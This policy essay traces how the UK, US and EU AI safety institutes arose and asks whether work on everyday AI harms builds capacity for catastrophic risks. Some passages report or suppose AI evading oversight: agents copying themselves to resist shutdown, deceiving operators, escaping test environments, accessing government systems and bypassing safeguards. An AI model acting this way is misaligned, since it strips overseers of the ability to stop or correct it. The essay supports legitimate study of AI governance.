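# The origins of government AI safety institutes in harm regulation and catastrophic-risk mandates

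## The bodies in question and the two kinds of mandate

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and study their possible dangers. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute, a small centre in the US Department of Commerce that has had three names in three years, and the European Union's AI Office. Japan, Singapore, Canada and France have similar bodies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes such institutes as one of the first AI governance models, perhaps the very first, that different governments adopted in much the same form.

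All of these governments already had authorities for unsafe products, fraud, discrimination and the misuse of personal data, and AI can make all of these problems worse. They could have made those authorities responsible for the new models, or created separate bodies for dangers that no authority covered. Their choices are relevant to the claim in AI policy that learning to handle AI's present harms makes institutions able to handle its catastrophic ones.

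### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters. Models lose frontier status as more capable ones appear. The model behind ChatGPT was a frontier model when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022, but it no longer is. Current examples are the newest flagship models from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, for the first major international summit on AI safety, adopted nearly the same idea. In their declaration, which Araujo and colleagues quote, they identified particular danger in general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models",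 and in some narrower systems that could also cause harm.

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass casualties or comparable damage. One example is a person with no scientific training making a working biological weapon with step-by-step help from a chatbot. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

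Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human oversight in a way people cannot readily stop. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, rather than only answering questions) might copy itself onto other machines when its operators try to shut it down. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, lists abilities that might lead to loss of control: deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Real incidents so far look less serious. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cite agents that have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Those agents did act outside human oversight, but escaping a test environment does not by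 itself show that people could not readily stop them.

### Harm regulators and frontier-risk bodies

A harm regulator is a public authority with legal powers over everyday harms such as fraud, discrimination, privacy breaches, unsafe products or harmful online content. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is a clear example. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how its staff crash cars carrying test dummies into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national safety standards. The agency also has decades of real accidents to learn from.

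A frontier-risk body is a public body whose main task is to understand or limit severe risks from frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute is the standard example. Its staff have no equivalent of road accident statistics, because most of the events they are meant to prevent have never happened. They have to rely on tests of what a model can do.

Most frontier-risk bodies are AI safety institutes, government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks, usually without power to enforce rules. Araujo and colleagues examined the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that none had regulatory powers or overall responsibility for AI in its country. They reason that agencies that already know a sector can best deal with AI's effects on it, while the most advanced models change so fast that a government needs a dedicated body to keep up. Some critics think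 the institutes specialise too much and may neglect fairness and bias.

The two mandates overlap in the British founding paper, though. It named four areas for early testing: misuse by malicious actors, weak safeguards, loss of control and "societal impacts". The last included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which harm regulators ordinarily handle. Michelle Donelan, the minister who signed the foreword, wrote that some of the risks already harm people and that the existence of others is "more contentious and polarising". The words "main task" therefore matter in the definition of a frontier-risk body, because such a body can also test for bias and still exist chiefly because of weapons and runaway systems.

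### Pre-deployment evaluation

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI systems, developed with the Commerce Department's centre and published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how it works. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because a procedure might yield either a useful material or a dangerous one, and the model has to decide how to respond. The test is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what the user already knows.

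Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time; the best scored about 67%. More worryingly for safeguards, models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use (serving good or bad ends) still answered it in most cases. The researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but did not find this pattern. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests and then score better on them than they should.

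A test like this is most useful before release, while the developer can still repair the safeguards or hold the model back. This is especially true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's internal parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. But before release only the developer has the model, so the government has to ask for access. A bad result also does not by itself stop a release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the British institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

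### What the three main bodies do today

The UK AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the British government, meant to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, and build testing tools, including Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that several other national institutes use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its testing.

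The British institute cannot compel a company to do anything, so its access to models depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The MPs counted ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or halt their deployment. Ministers seem in no hurry to make testing mandatory. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls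 for a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September to replace the older term. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its staff evaluate models for capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.

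CAISSI cannot compel companies either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes "voluntary agreements" with developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the wider federal framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalised in August 2026 but did not publish, is voluntary too. In November ABC News put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. NIST is nonetheless taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring uplift.

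The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and regulates AI across the EU market under a general law, the AI Act. It also does much of what an AI safety institute does. Araujo and colleagues point to its dedicated safety unit, its emphasis on evaluating general-purpose models and its membership in the international network of institutes. It is the only one of the three bodies with the power to compel companies. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine the companies that provide them.

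### Foundings and renamings, 2023 to 2026

Araujo and colleagues supply the dates up to October 2024.

- April 2023: the UK government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- September 2023: the UK government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: the taskforce becomes the UK AI Safety Institute, and the US government announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- Early 2024: the EU launches its AI Office.
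- February 2024: Japan establishes an AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Singapore designates its existing Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute.
- By October 2024: Canada and France have each started a comparable body.
- 14 February 2025: the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute, in an announcement that ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reproduces.
- 3 June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) covered the change, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* gives the day.
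- By 28 October 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI. FedScoop was calling it "recently renamed" on that date.

The abbreviations are easy to confuse. "AISI" can mean the British body under either of its last two names or the American body before June 2025, and the American body's last two abbreviations differ by only one letter.

### Why origin matters

The date a body was founded doesn't show what its founders had to build with. If governments built their frontier-risk bodies on harm regulators, by moving across the people who had investigated biased hiring software, reusing their tests and extending their legal powers, that would be evidence that practice on small problems prepares a state for large ones. A government worried about catastrophe would then have a reason to spend more on ordinary AI regulation now. If governments instead used new people and new methods, and the bodies inherited no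 powers, that evidence is missing. Practice on small problems might still help, because a government in a hurry may never have tried the regulators, and we could then infer little from their failure to contribute about what they could have contributed. But anyone who claims that it helps would need evidence from somewhere other than the history of these bodies.

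## What counts as an origin, and what counts as capacity transfer

Whether a frontier-risk body "came from" ordinary regulation is open to dispute, because a public body has several origins at once. Its budget may come from one ministry, its staff from a university, and its legal powers from an act passed to regulate household appliances. "Capacity" is also ambiguous, since a body can have highly skilled staff but no power to make anyone follow their advice.

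### Five tests of origin

In a hypothetical country, ministers read that a chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Alarmed, they set up a Model Testing Unit inside the national consumer authority, which mostly handles faulty heaters and misleading advertisements but has spare office space. The unit's first twenty employees come from AI companies and university laboratories, and they bring the tests they wrote there. The ministers have no time to pass a new law, so they rely on the product safety act, which lets the authority demand documents from manufacturers and order recalls.

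Whether this unit grew out of a harm regulator depends on which fact one looks at.

| Test | Question | The invented unit | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which event or fear moved the government to act? | Fear of an amateur growing a virus | Severe risk |
| Parent organisation | Where does the body sit? | The consumer authority | Harm regulation |
| First staff | Where did the first employees work before? | AI companies and universities | Outside government |
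| Methods | Who developed the methods it began with? | The same companies and universities | Outside government |
| Legal powers | Which law does it rely on? | The product safety act | Harm regulation |

An official could credit consumer protection by citing the body's parent organisation and legal powers, while a sceptic could dispute that by citing everything else about the body. Both would be accurate, so anyone making a claim about "the origin" of a body needs to state which test they are using.

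The parent organisation is the easiest of these facts to look up and probably the most misleading. Ministers choose a host for many reasons, including spare office space, and a new unit can share a building with investigators for years without learning anything from them. Araujo and colleagues note that Japan's AI safety institute sits within the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, but we can't infer from that alone whether its staff can test a model for biological dangers.

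A body's first staff and methods are better evidence, because they are what it works with on its first day. But a government can only copy methods that already exist. Araujo and colleagues write that safety evaluations took off in companies and a few non-profit research organisations in late 2022 and early 2023. A government looking for such tests in 2023 would naturally have gone to them, whatever it thought of its harm regulators.

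### Five parts of capacity

Capacity is whatever lets a body do its job. For a frontier-risk body, that means expertise, methods, access to models and information, legal powers, and secure funding.

The history of factory regulation in the Industrial Revolution illustrates why powers and expertise should be treated separately. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described it at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Parliament had passed laws to protect children who worked in mills and factories, he said, but the laws achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes both legislation and "institutions with deep expertise to act".

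Before the inspectorate, Britain had rules but hardly anyone to apply them. By contrast, the AI Security Institute, whose hundred-odd technical experts Narayan praised later in the same speech, has people who understand the models but no power to compel the companies that make them. The four inspectors also show why funding is on the list, since however skilled they were, they could not have visited thousands of mills very often.

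Experts can also lack good methods. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argued that the techniques for measuring AI risk are rudimentary by the standards of any other science. Red-teamers test a model by trying to provoke it into bad behaviour, but their improvised attempts don't produce reproducible measurements. A team of excellent chemists using such methods might find something frightening in a model and still be unable to tell whether last year's model was safer.

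Access to models doesn't necessarily depend on legal powers. Araujo and colleagues think being part of government probably helped the early institutes negotiate for it, because a company that refuses has to worry about tougher enforcement later. Negotiated access can also stop, as it did for the British testers in September 2026.

Legal powers can be unsuited to the job. The invented unit can order a recall, which works well for heaters. But a recall comes after the sale, which is too late for an open-weight model.

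People who want to strengthen existing regulators tend to ask for several of these things at once. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the British think tank the Tony Blair Institute, calls for giving them significantly more funding, AI expertise and powers. A government could easily grant the powers, since writing them down costs little, and leave the funding and expertise for later.

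### Three routes of transfer

Capacity can move from a harm regulator to a frontier-risk body in three ways. In inheritance, the regulator becomes the frontier-risk body. For example, a consumer authority's AI team might drop its old caseload to work on weapons and runaway systems. In extension, the regulator keeps its old work and the government adds frontier duties. In borrowing, the government sets up a new body that takes staff, tools or law from a regulator, which otherwise carries on as before.

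Formally, the Model Testing Unit is an extension, because the consumer authority now has duties covering frontier models as well as heaters. The authority supplied a legal power and some desks, but its heater investigators contributed nothing to the unit's expertise or tests. An account of an institute's origin therefore has to identify both the route and the parts of capacity that were transferred.

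The claim at issue is also specifically about learning to handle *AI* harms. The unit's recall power comes from a law about household goods. If that power works against a dangerous model, the credit belongs to consumer law, because nobody acquired the power by working on biased hiring software or faked videos. Capacity transfer in the strict sense happens only when capacity that people built for present AI harms becomes usable against catastrophic risks. A tool that is transferred but never used doesn't count.

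There can also be reverse transfer, in which capacity built for catastrophic risks becomes usable by harm regulators. For example, the authority's ordinary investigators might start using the unit's tests on a chatbot that gives people bad loan advice.

### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the transfer claim is that learning to handle present AI harms makes institutions ready for catastrophic ones. The moderate version is that some parts of capacity carry over, so institutions have less to build. The weak version is that rules and tools for present harms will sometimes be usable in a hurry and are better than nothing. Historical evidence could refute the strong version by showing that a single part of capacity was missing, but it could hardly ever refute the weak version.

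The best-known argument related to this claim is OpenAI's case for releasing its models gradually, though that argument is mostly about time. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening" and to put regulation in place. It listed bias and job displacement among the questions society would face on the way, and warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm. It did not write that practice on bias would prepare anyone to deal with superintelligence. OpenAI also wrote that institutions would need "additional capabilities and experience" before they were ready for complex decisions about AGI. Gradual release may provide the experience, but it is less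 clear where the capabilities would come from.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explains how the company arrived at this view. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, which is why, it says, it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a continuous series of systems, so that people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. But it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that remark concerned its own technical work, not governments. The current wording, in Altman's *Our principles* (2026), is broader. Writing as OpenAI's chief executive, he said that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", but added that this was not the company's only safety strategy.

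OpenAI sells the models whose release it is defending, which is a reason to scrutinize its argument but doesn't make the argument wrong. The company also limits the argument in a way that some of its critics would accept. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two possible futures. If AI develops like earlier technologies, society gets a chance to adapt and conventional policy tools should work. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, the company expects typical regulation to achieve little. It would then want to work closely with national governments and their safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. On this account, whether present practice helps depends on how fast the models improve, which no regulator controls.

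A more recent OpenAI comparison has the same difficulty. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) uses "AI resilience" for everything that helps a society withstand and recover from disruption from AI, and compares it to seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash testing. Societies developed those measures over decades in response to fatal car accidents, but an engineered pandemic might not give them a second chance to get the safeguards right.

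Mike Kubzansky, chief executive of the American philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, came close to making the strong version of the argument. He argued that building institutions and laws for generative AI today would reduce present harms and also "ensure we are prepared for the longer-term uncertainties". "Ensure" makes this a strong claim, but he wrote of uncertainties rather than catastrophes, so the reader has to infer that the preparation would extend to catastrophic risks.

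Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), make the moderate version explicit in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that regulating with immediate harms in view "can lay the groundwork" for regulating more advanced AI. In their account, legislators can amend an existing law when a new threat appears instead of starting afresh. If the government had to screen models for present harms, it would also have a chance to spot dangerous ones. Red-teaming a model for toxic outputs also helps to show how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Of the five parts, these arguments concern legal powers, access and methods.

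Tokson and colleagues, though, want oversight at every major stage, from a model's design to the adjustments its developer makes after release. Under the alternative, point-of-use regulation, each sector's authority regulates AI where people apply it. An employment regulator could then check whether a program for sorting job applications marks women down without learning how the underlying model was trained. Its staff would gain experience with AI harms, but little of it would help them judge a frontier model before release. The professors' mechanism, if it works, would therefore apply mainly to regulators who examine the models themselves.

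Arnold and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that regulating any AI risk, "existential or otherwise", takes regulators with the knowledge and resources to keep up. They want better pay for public-sector experts, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents and clear rules on liability, and they think people worried about bias and people worried about extinction should campaign for these together. They are claiming that the two groups have needs in common, and it doesn't follow that capacity built for one could serve the other. The idea that a body built to deal with bias could later serve against catastrophe is a natural reading of their argument, but they leave it implied.

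### The academic background

These policy arguments had academic predecessors. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed three activities meant to satisfy both camps: changing the social norms of AI researchers, doing technical research on making any AI more beneficial, and making policy to improve the effects of all AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. That claim does not specify whether the effect would come from building capacity or from something else, such as a precedent that later governments find hard to undo.

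Stix and Maas (2021) state the weak version most clearly in *Bridging the Gap*. They wrote that current regulatory initiatives are "not always directly transferable" but not irrelevant either, and can often supply the "second-best tools" for new AI problems. They admitted that using these tools has pitfalls, but thought it often better than waiting for slow new legislation. They also addressed the objection that future AI may differ so much from today's that present work will be useless. They doubted that many people hold this view deeply, and suggested that current policy and research may stay useful for longer than sceptics assume.

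The labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some confusion in this literature. Prunkl and Whittlestone showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that writers use them for four different things: how capable the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For capacity transfer, the important difference is in how extreme the effects are, along with the uncertainty that usually comes with extreme effects. A current model might help somebody make a weapon next month, which would be near-term in every sense except that no regulator has dealt with such a case before. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks within AI safety. That seems reasonable for a research field, but agencies work under statutes and job descriptions that do set boundaries.

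Even if much capacity transfers, it may not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers the reply that institutions will adapt, as they did in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. It grants that institutions can anticipate risks and restrict dangerous uses, but points out that they may improve and still fall behind if models' abilities grow faster than the means of controlling them. This is a serious problem for the strong version. The moderate version still holds, because a regulator with a head start would not fall as far behind as one without it.

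### Imprinting and absorptive capacity

Researchers who study organisations have worked on both halves of this problem, though with construction firms and calculator makers in mind.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 chapter of the *Handbook of Organizations* that the society around a new organisation shapes its form, and that the form often survives later attempts to change it. *Social Structure & Organizations*, a guide to the chapter by the podcast Talking About Organizations, calls this an imprinting effect. A later printing of the argument, *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, gives the building trade as an example. The trade's system of specialised craft workers and subcontractors developed in European cities before the industrial revolution and survives partly because it suits the work and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

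If Stinchcombe is right, a frontier-risk body's first staff and methods should shape it for a long time. A body that researchers founded around model testing should still look like a research laboratory years later, even if ministers have changed its name and mission. A harm regulator that receives frontier duties should tend to handle them like the rest of its work, by waiting for a complaint, opening a case and issuing a fine. That approach suits catastrophic risks poorly, because the first complaint might come only after many people have been hurt. Imprinting is therefore a reason to doubt extension. But new kinds of organisation often fail because people have yet to work out how to run them, a problem Stinchcombe called the "liability of newness". A government might therefore sensibly put a new unit inside an old agency, even if the agency knew nothing about the subject.

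On capacity, the relevant work is *Absorptive Capacity*, by the business scholars Cohen and Levinthal (1990). They used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students learning the programming language LISP did much better if they already knew another language, Pascal, partly because they already understood the concepts. The prior knowledge has to be related to the new information, however. For example, a number of firms dropped out when the calculator industry moved from electromechanical machines to electronic ones.

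This is the best theoretical support for the moderate version, and it shows where to look for transfer. A regulator whose statisticians have tested hiring systems for bias should learn frontier evaluation faster than one whose lawyers have only read companies' replies to questionnaires, because the statisticians already know how to run a system many times and count the results. For some tests, the regulator would still need someone who knows how to grow a virus.

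Cohen and Levinthal also give reasons for pessimism. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer knows enough to notice what it is missing. They call this "lockout". Hiring a few experts only partly helps, since they need colleagues who can understand them, and much of what they need to know about the organisation comes only from working there. People who repeat the same task get better at it, but they don't gain the variety of knowledge that helps with something new, and may even lose some of it. A regulator that has handled ten thousand privacy complaints could therefore be less prepared for a new kind of problem than one that has handled fifty very different cases.

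Cohen and Levinthal wrote about companies, which invest in knowledge because they expect to profit from it, so their idea applies to public agencies only by analogy. If the analogy holds, extension can work when the regulator's existing knowledge is close enough to the new task. Under imprinting, old habits would probably get in the way even then. To find out, researchers can watch whether staff at a harm regulator that has received frontier duties test models before release or wait for complaints.

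## The United Kingdom: a new unit created outside the existing regulators

Britain has no such regulator, because in 2023 ministers gave the work on frontier models to a new unit and left the harm regulators as they were. They had not planned this unit at the start of the year. The government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI harms to existing regulators. The data protection regulator would deal with misuse of personal data, the financial regulator with AI in lending, and the Health and Safety Executive with dangerous machines at work. All would follow five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, which ministers did not initially intend to put into law.

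This approach regulated AI at the point of use, which suited general-purpose models poorly. A financial regulator could examine a bank's chatbot, but the same underlying model might also be helping students with chemistry and hackers with code, and no regulator was responsible for examining the model itself.

### From adopting AI to testing it

The unit that eventually took on that job was set up for a different one. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses.) The announcement focused mostly on building Britain's own expertise in these models and putting them to use, with the first trials in public services.

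Accounts of this first purpose differ. In a statement that UK Parliament published in September 2023, the government said it had announced the money to "help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI". Computer Weekly reported that the government had created the body to carry out safety research and advise on risks and opportunities. The government's version is probably closer to what ministers intended in April, because the institute's founding paper lists finding new uses for AI in the public sector as a core part of the taskforce's mission, and a team of safety researchers would be unlikely to be given that task.

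On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement mentioned risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. By the end of June, Sunak had announced the Bletchley summit and chosen Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race towards what he called God-like AI.

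The order of events is consistent with three executives having persuaded the British government to worry about catastrophe, but many other people were raising the subject too. A week after the meeting, hundreds of researchers and executives, including all three men, signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The government clearly did get a promise of access from the companies. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Sunak announced that year that the leading developers had pledged the taskforce "priority access" to their systems. The British testers therefore got their access through a prime minister's dealings with company heads, without any regulator's involvement.

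On 7 September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating" risk at the frontier, according to the ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2023). In the taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth wrote that a system approaching human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and that one better at modelling biology could do the same for biological threats (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He argued that companies would be "marking their own homework" unless someone neutral ran the tests.

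The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the last day of the summit. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute took the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept two policy functions: identifying new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Ministers had given roughly these purposes when they announced the taskforce in April. The department's new Central AI Risk Function, which monitored AI risks for the whole government, also stayed separate from the institute. The institute was to send it up-to-date information about frontier models so that the regulatory framework could keep pace.

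### The five tests applied

The government set up the taskforce in response to the arrival of a new kind of model. In the foreword to the founding paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. The comparison suits both of the government's motives, since Sputnik made Americans fear that they were falling behind and that they were in danger. Ministers talked mainly about keeping up in April 2023 and mainly about danger by September. They did not present the taskforce at either point as a response to cases a regulator was handling, such as a run of complaints about biased software.

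The taskforce sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a policy ministry with about 1,500 civil servants that had never regulated AI. Hogarth called the unit "a start-up inside government" and reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The department's most senior official answered for the taskforce's spending, and the usual rules on conflicts of interest and appointments applied. The department supplied money, accountability and a route to ministers, but very little knowledge of frontier models. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, he found one frontier AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April.

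Hogarth measured his progress by the team's combined years of experience. Rajkumar had three years, the team had more than 50 eleven weeks later, and Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 by the end of October. This is a crude measure of expertise, because ten people with one year each would count for more than one person with nine. According to the report, team members came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety research organisations, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Nobody named in the report had come from a harm regulator.

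The advisers had slightly more varied backgrounds. Of the first seven members of the advisory board, two were prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and three held national security posts, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who could speak about AI in GP surgeries, and the vice chair, Matt Clifford, an investor who also chaired the government's research agency ARIA. Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, came closest to having experience of harm regulation, with one line in his biography mentioning earlier civil service work on online harms.

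A board drawn from so small a field is prone to conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's new global lobbying role at Anthropic, which he intended to hold while chairing ARIA. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), is about ARIA, not the institute. But if a government staffs a unit with people who know frontier AI, many of them will have worked for the companies it tests, or may do so later. Inspectors from a harm regulator would have known less about frontier AI but probably had fewer such ties.

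The taskforce also took its methods from outside organisations. Its most important early partner was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested whether unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models could copy themselves and adapt. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, worked on AI and cyberattacks, under a specialist who had led the safety evaluation of an OpenAI coding model. The taskforce also planned to work with RAND, an American research organisation. By the end of October it had 11 partners, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models. One early partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, had a broader concern. It is a non-profit that works on governing new technology, and two of its founders joined the taskforce on secondment to design "social evaluations".

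Older forms of safety regulation supplied some ideas. The founding paper noted that sectors such as nuclear power and food safety had long used processes similar to some of those it proposed for sharing information. It also said the institute would draw on auditing practice and safety-critical infrastructure when designing tests of safeguards.

The institute received no legal powers. The founding paper said the institute was "not a regulator", and its channels for sharing information with companies were voluntary.

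The British institute does not trace back to a harm regulator on any of the five tests. It did borrow from the defence and intelligence community, whose expertise the founding paper promised to use. The paper argued that only governments could run certain tests, because those tests require "very sensitive knowledge" about national security. That is a good reason for a public body to do some of this testing. It is also a reason ministers might have passed over even excellent harm regulators, since officials who can detect bias in a hiring program do not usually know how nerve agents are made.

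### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was probably the existing public body best placed to grow into the institute. The government set it up in 2018 to advise on data and AI, and in 2020 it published a long review of bias in algorithmic decisions in recruitment, finance, policing and local government. It advised on harms but did not regulate them, as it had no power to fine or inspect anyone. By 2023 it had worked on AI for five years, and it belonged to the same department as the taskforce.

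In September 2023, the government closed the centre's advisory board in the same month that the taskforce announced its own. In February 2024 it renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which stayed in the department and helped organisations adopt AI in a trustworthy way. The new name suggests that ministers had come to see the centre's job as promoting adoption. They kept its experts on bias on that work and hired other people to deal with the dangers of AI.

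Some of the centre's work may still have reached the institute. The founding paper said that tests of "societal impacts" would build on existing British work, listing the centre first among sources that included the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It also mentioned the department's collection of techniques for checking AI systems, which the centre had put together. Using this work would count as borrowing methods, under the definitions used here, in one of the institute's four areas of testing. Neither the founding paper nor the first progress report mentions any transfer of the centre's staff, budget or duties.

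By Hogarth's count, the department had only one frontier researcher in June 2023. If that is right, five years of advising on AI harms had not produced a single person at the centre whom he would have counted. This is limited evidence against capacity transfer, because Hogarth was arguing for rapid hiring and his count left out the skills that the centre did have, such as designing audits, surveying the public and explaining algorithms to officials. Those skills might have helped with the harder question of what a test result means for policy, but ministers did not merge the two teams, so the idea was not tried.

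### A broad mandate and its critics

The new institute's stated remit was very broad. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI, which it described as extreme but very unlikely. The founding paper defined AI safety just as broadly, including psychological, social and economic harms to individuals and nations. It proposed tools for analysing training data for bias and a system, much like a regulator's complaints service, for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use.

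The work on societal impacts would have differed from the rest in its timing. According to the founding paper, these evaluations would happen partly after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. Researchers can often tell whether a chatbot gives women worse advice than men only once many people are using it, but testing for biological weapons can't wait for incident reports. To take both tasks seriously, the institute would have needed something like a regulator's methods for societal impacts and a laboratory's for biological weapons. Its early staff and partners equipped it much better for the laboratory work.

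The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, that government policy had moved too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety. It considered the most immediate dangers to be AI making familiar crimes easier, such as cyberattacks, fraud and the production of child abuse images. It wanted faster support for the regulators and warned about groupthink and undue industry influence over policy. Hogarth had been a witness at the committee's first hearing on the subject, on 12 September 2023, five days after his taskforce added "frontier" to its name. The committee's *Large language models* (2023) lists him with the head of the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and a policy chief from the AI company Stability AI.

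The peers' complaint was about balance. They thought catastrophe unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and they asked the new institute to set out the technical routes by which it might happen and the warning signs to look for.

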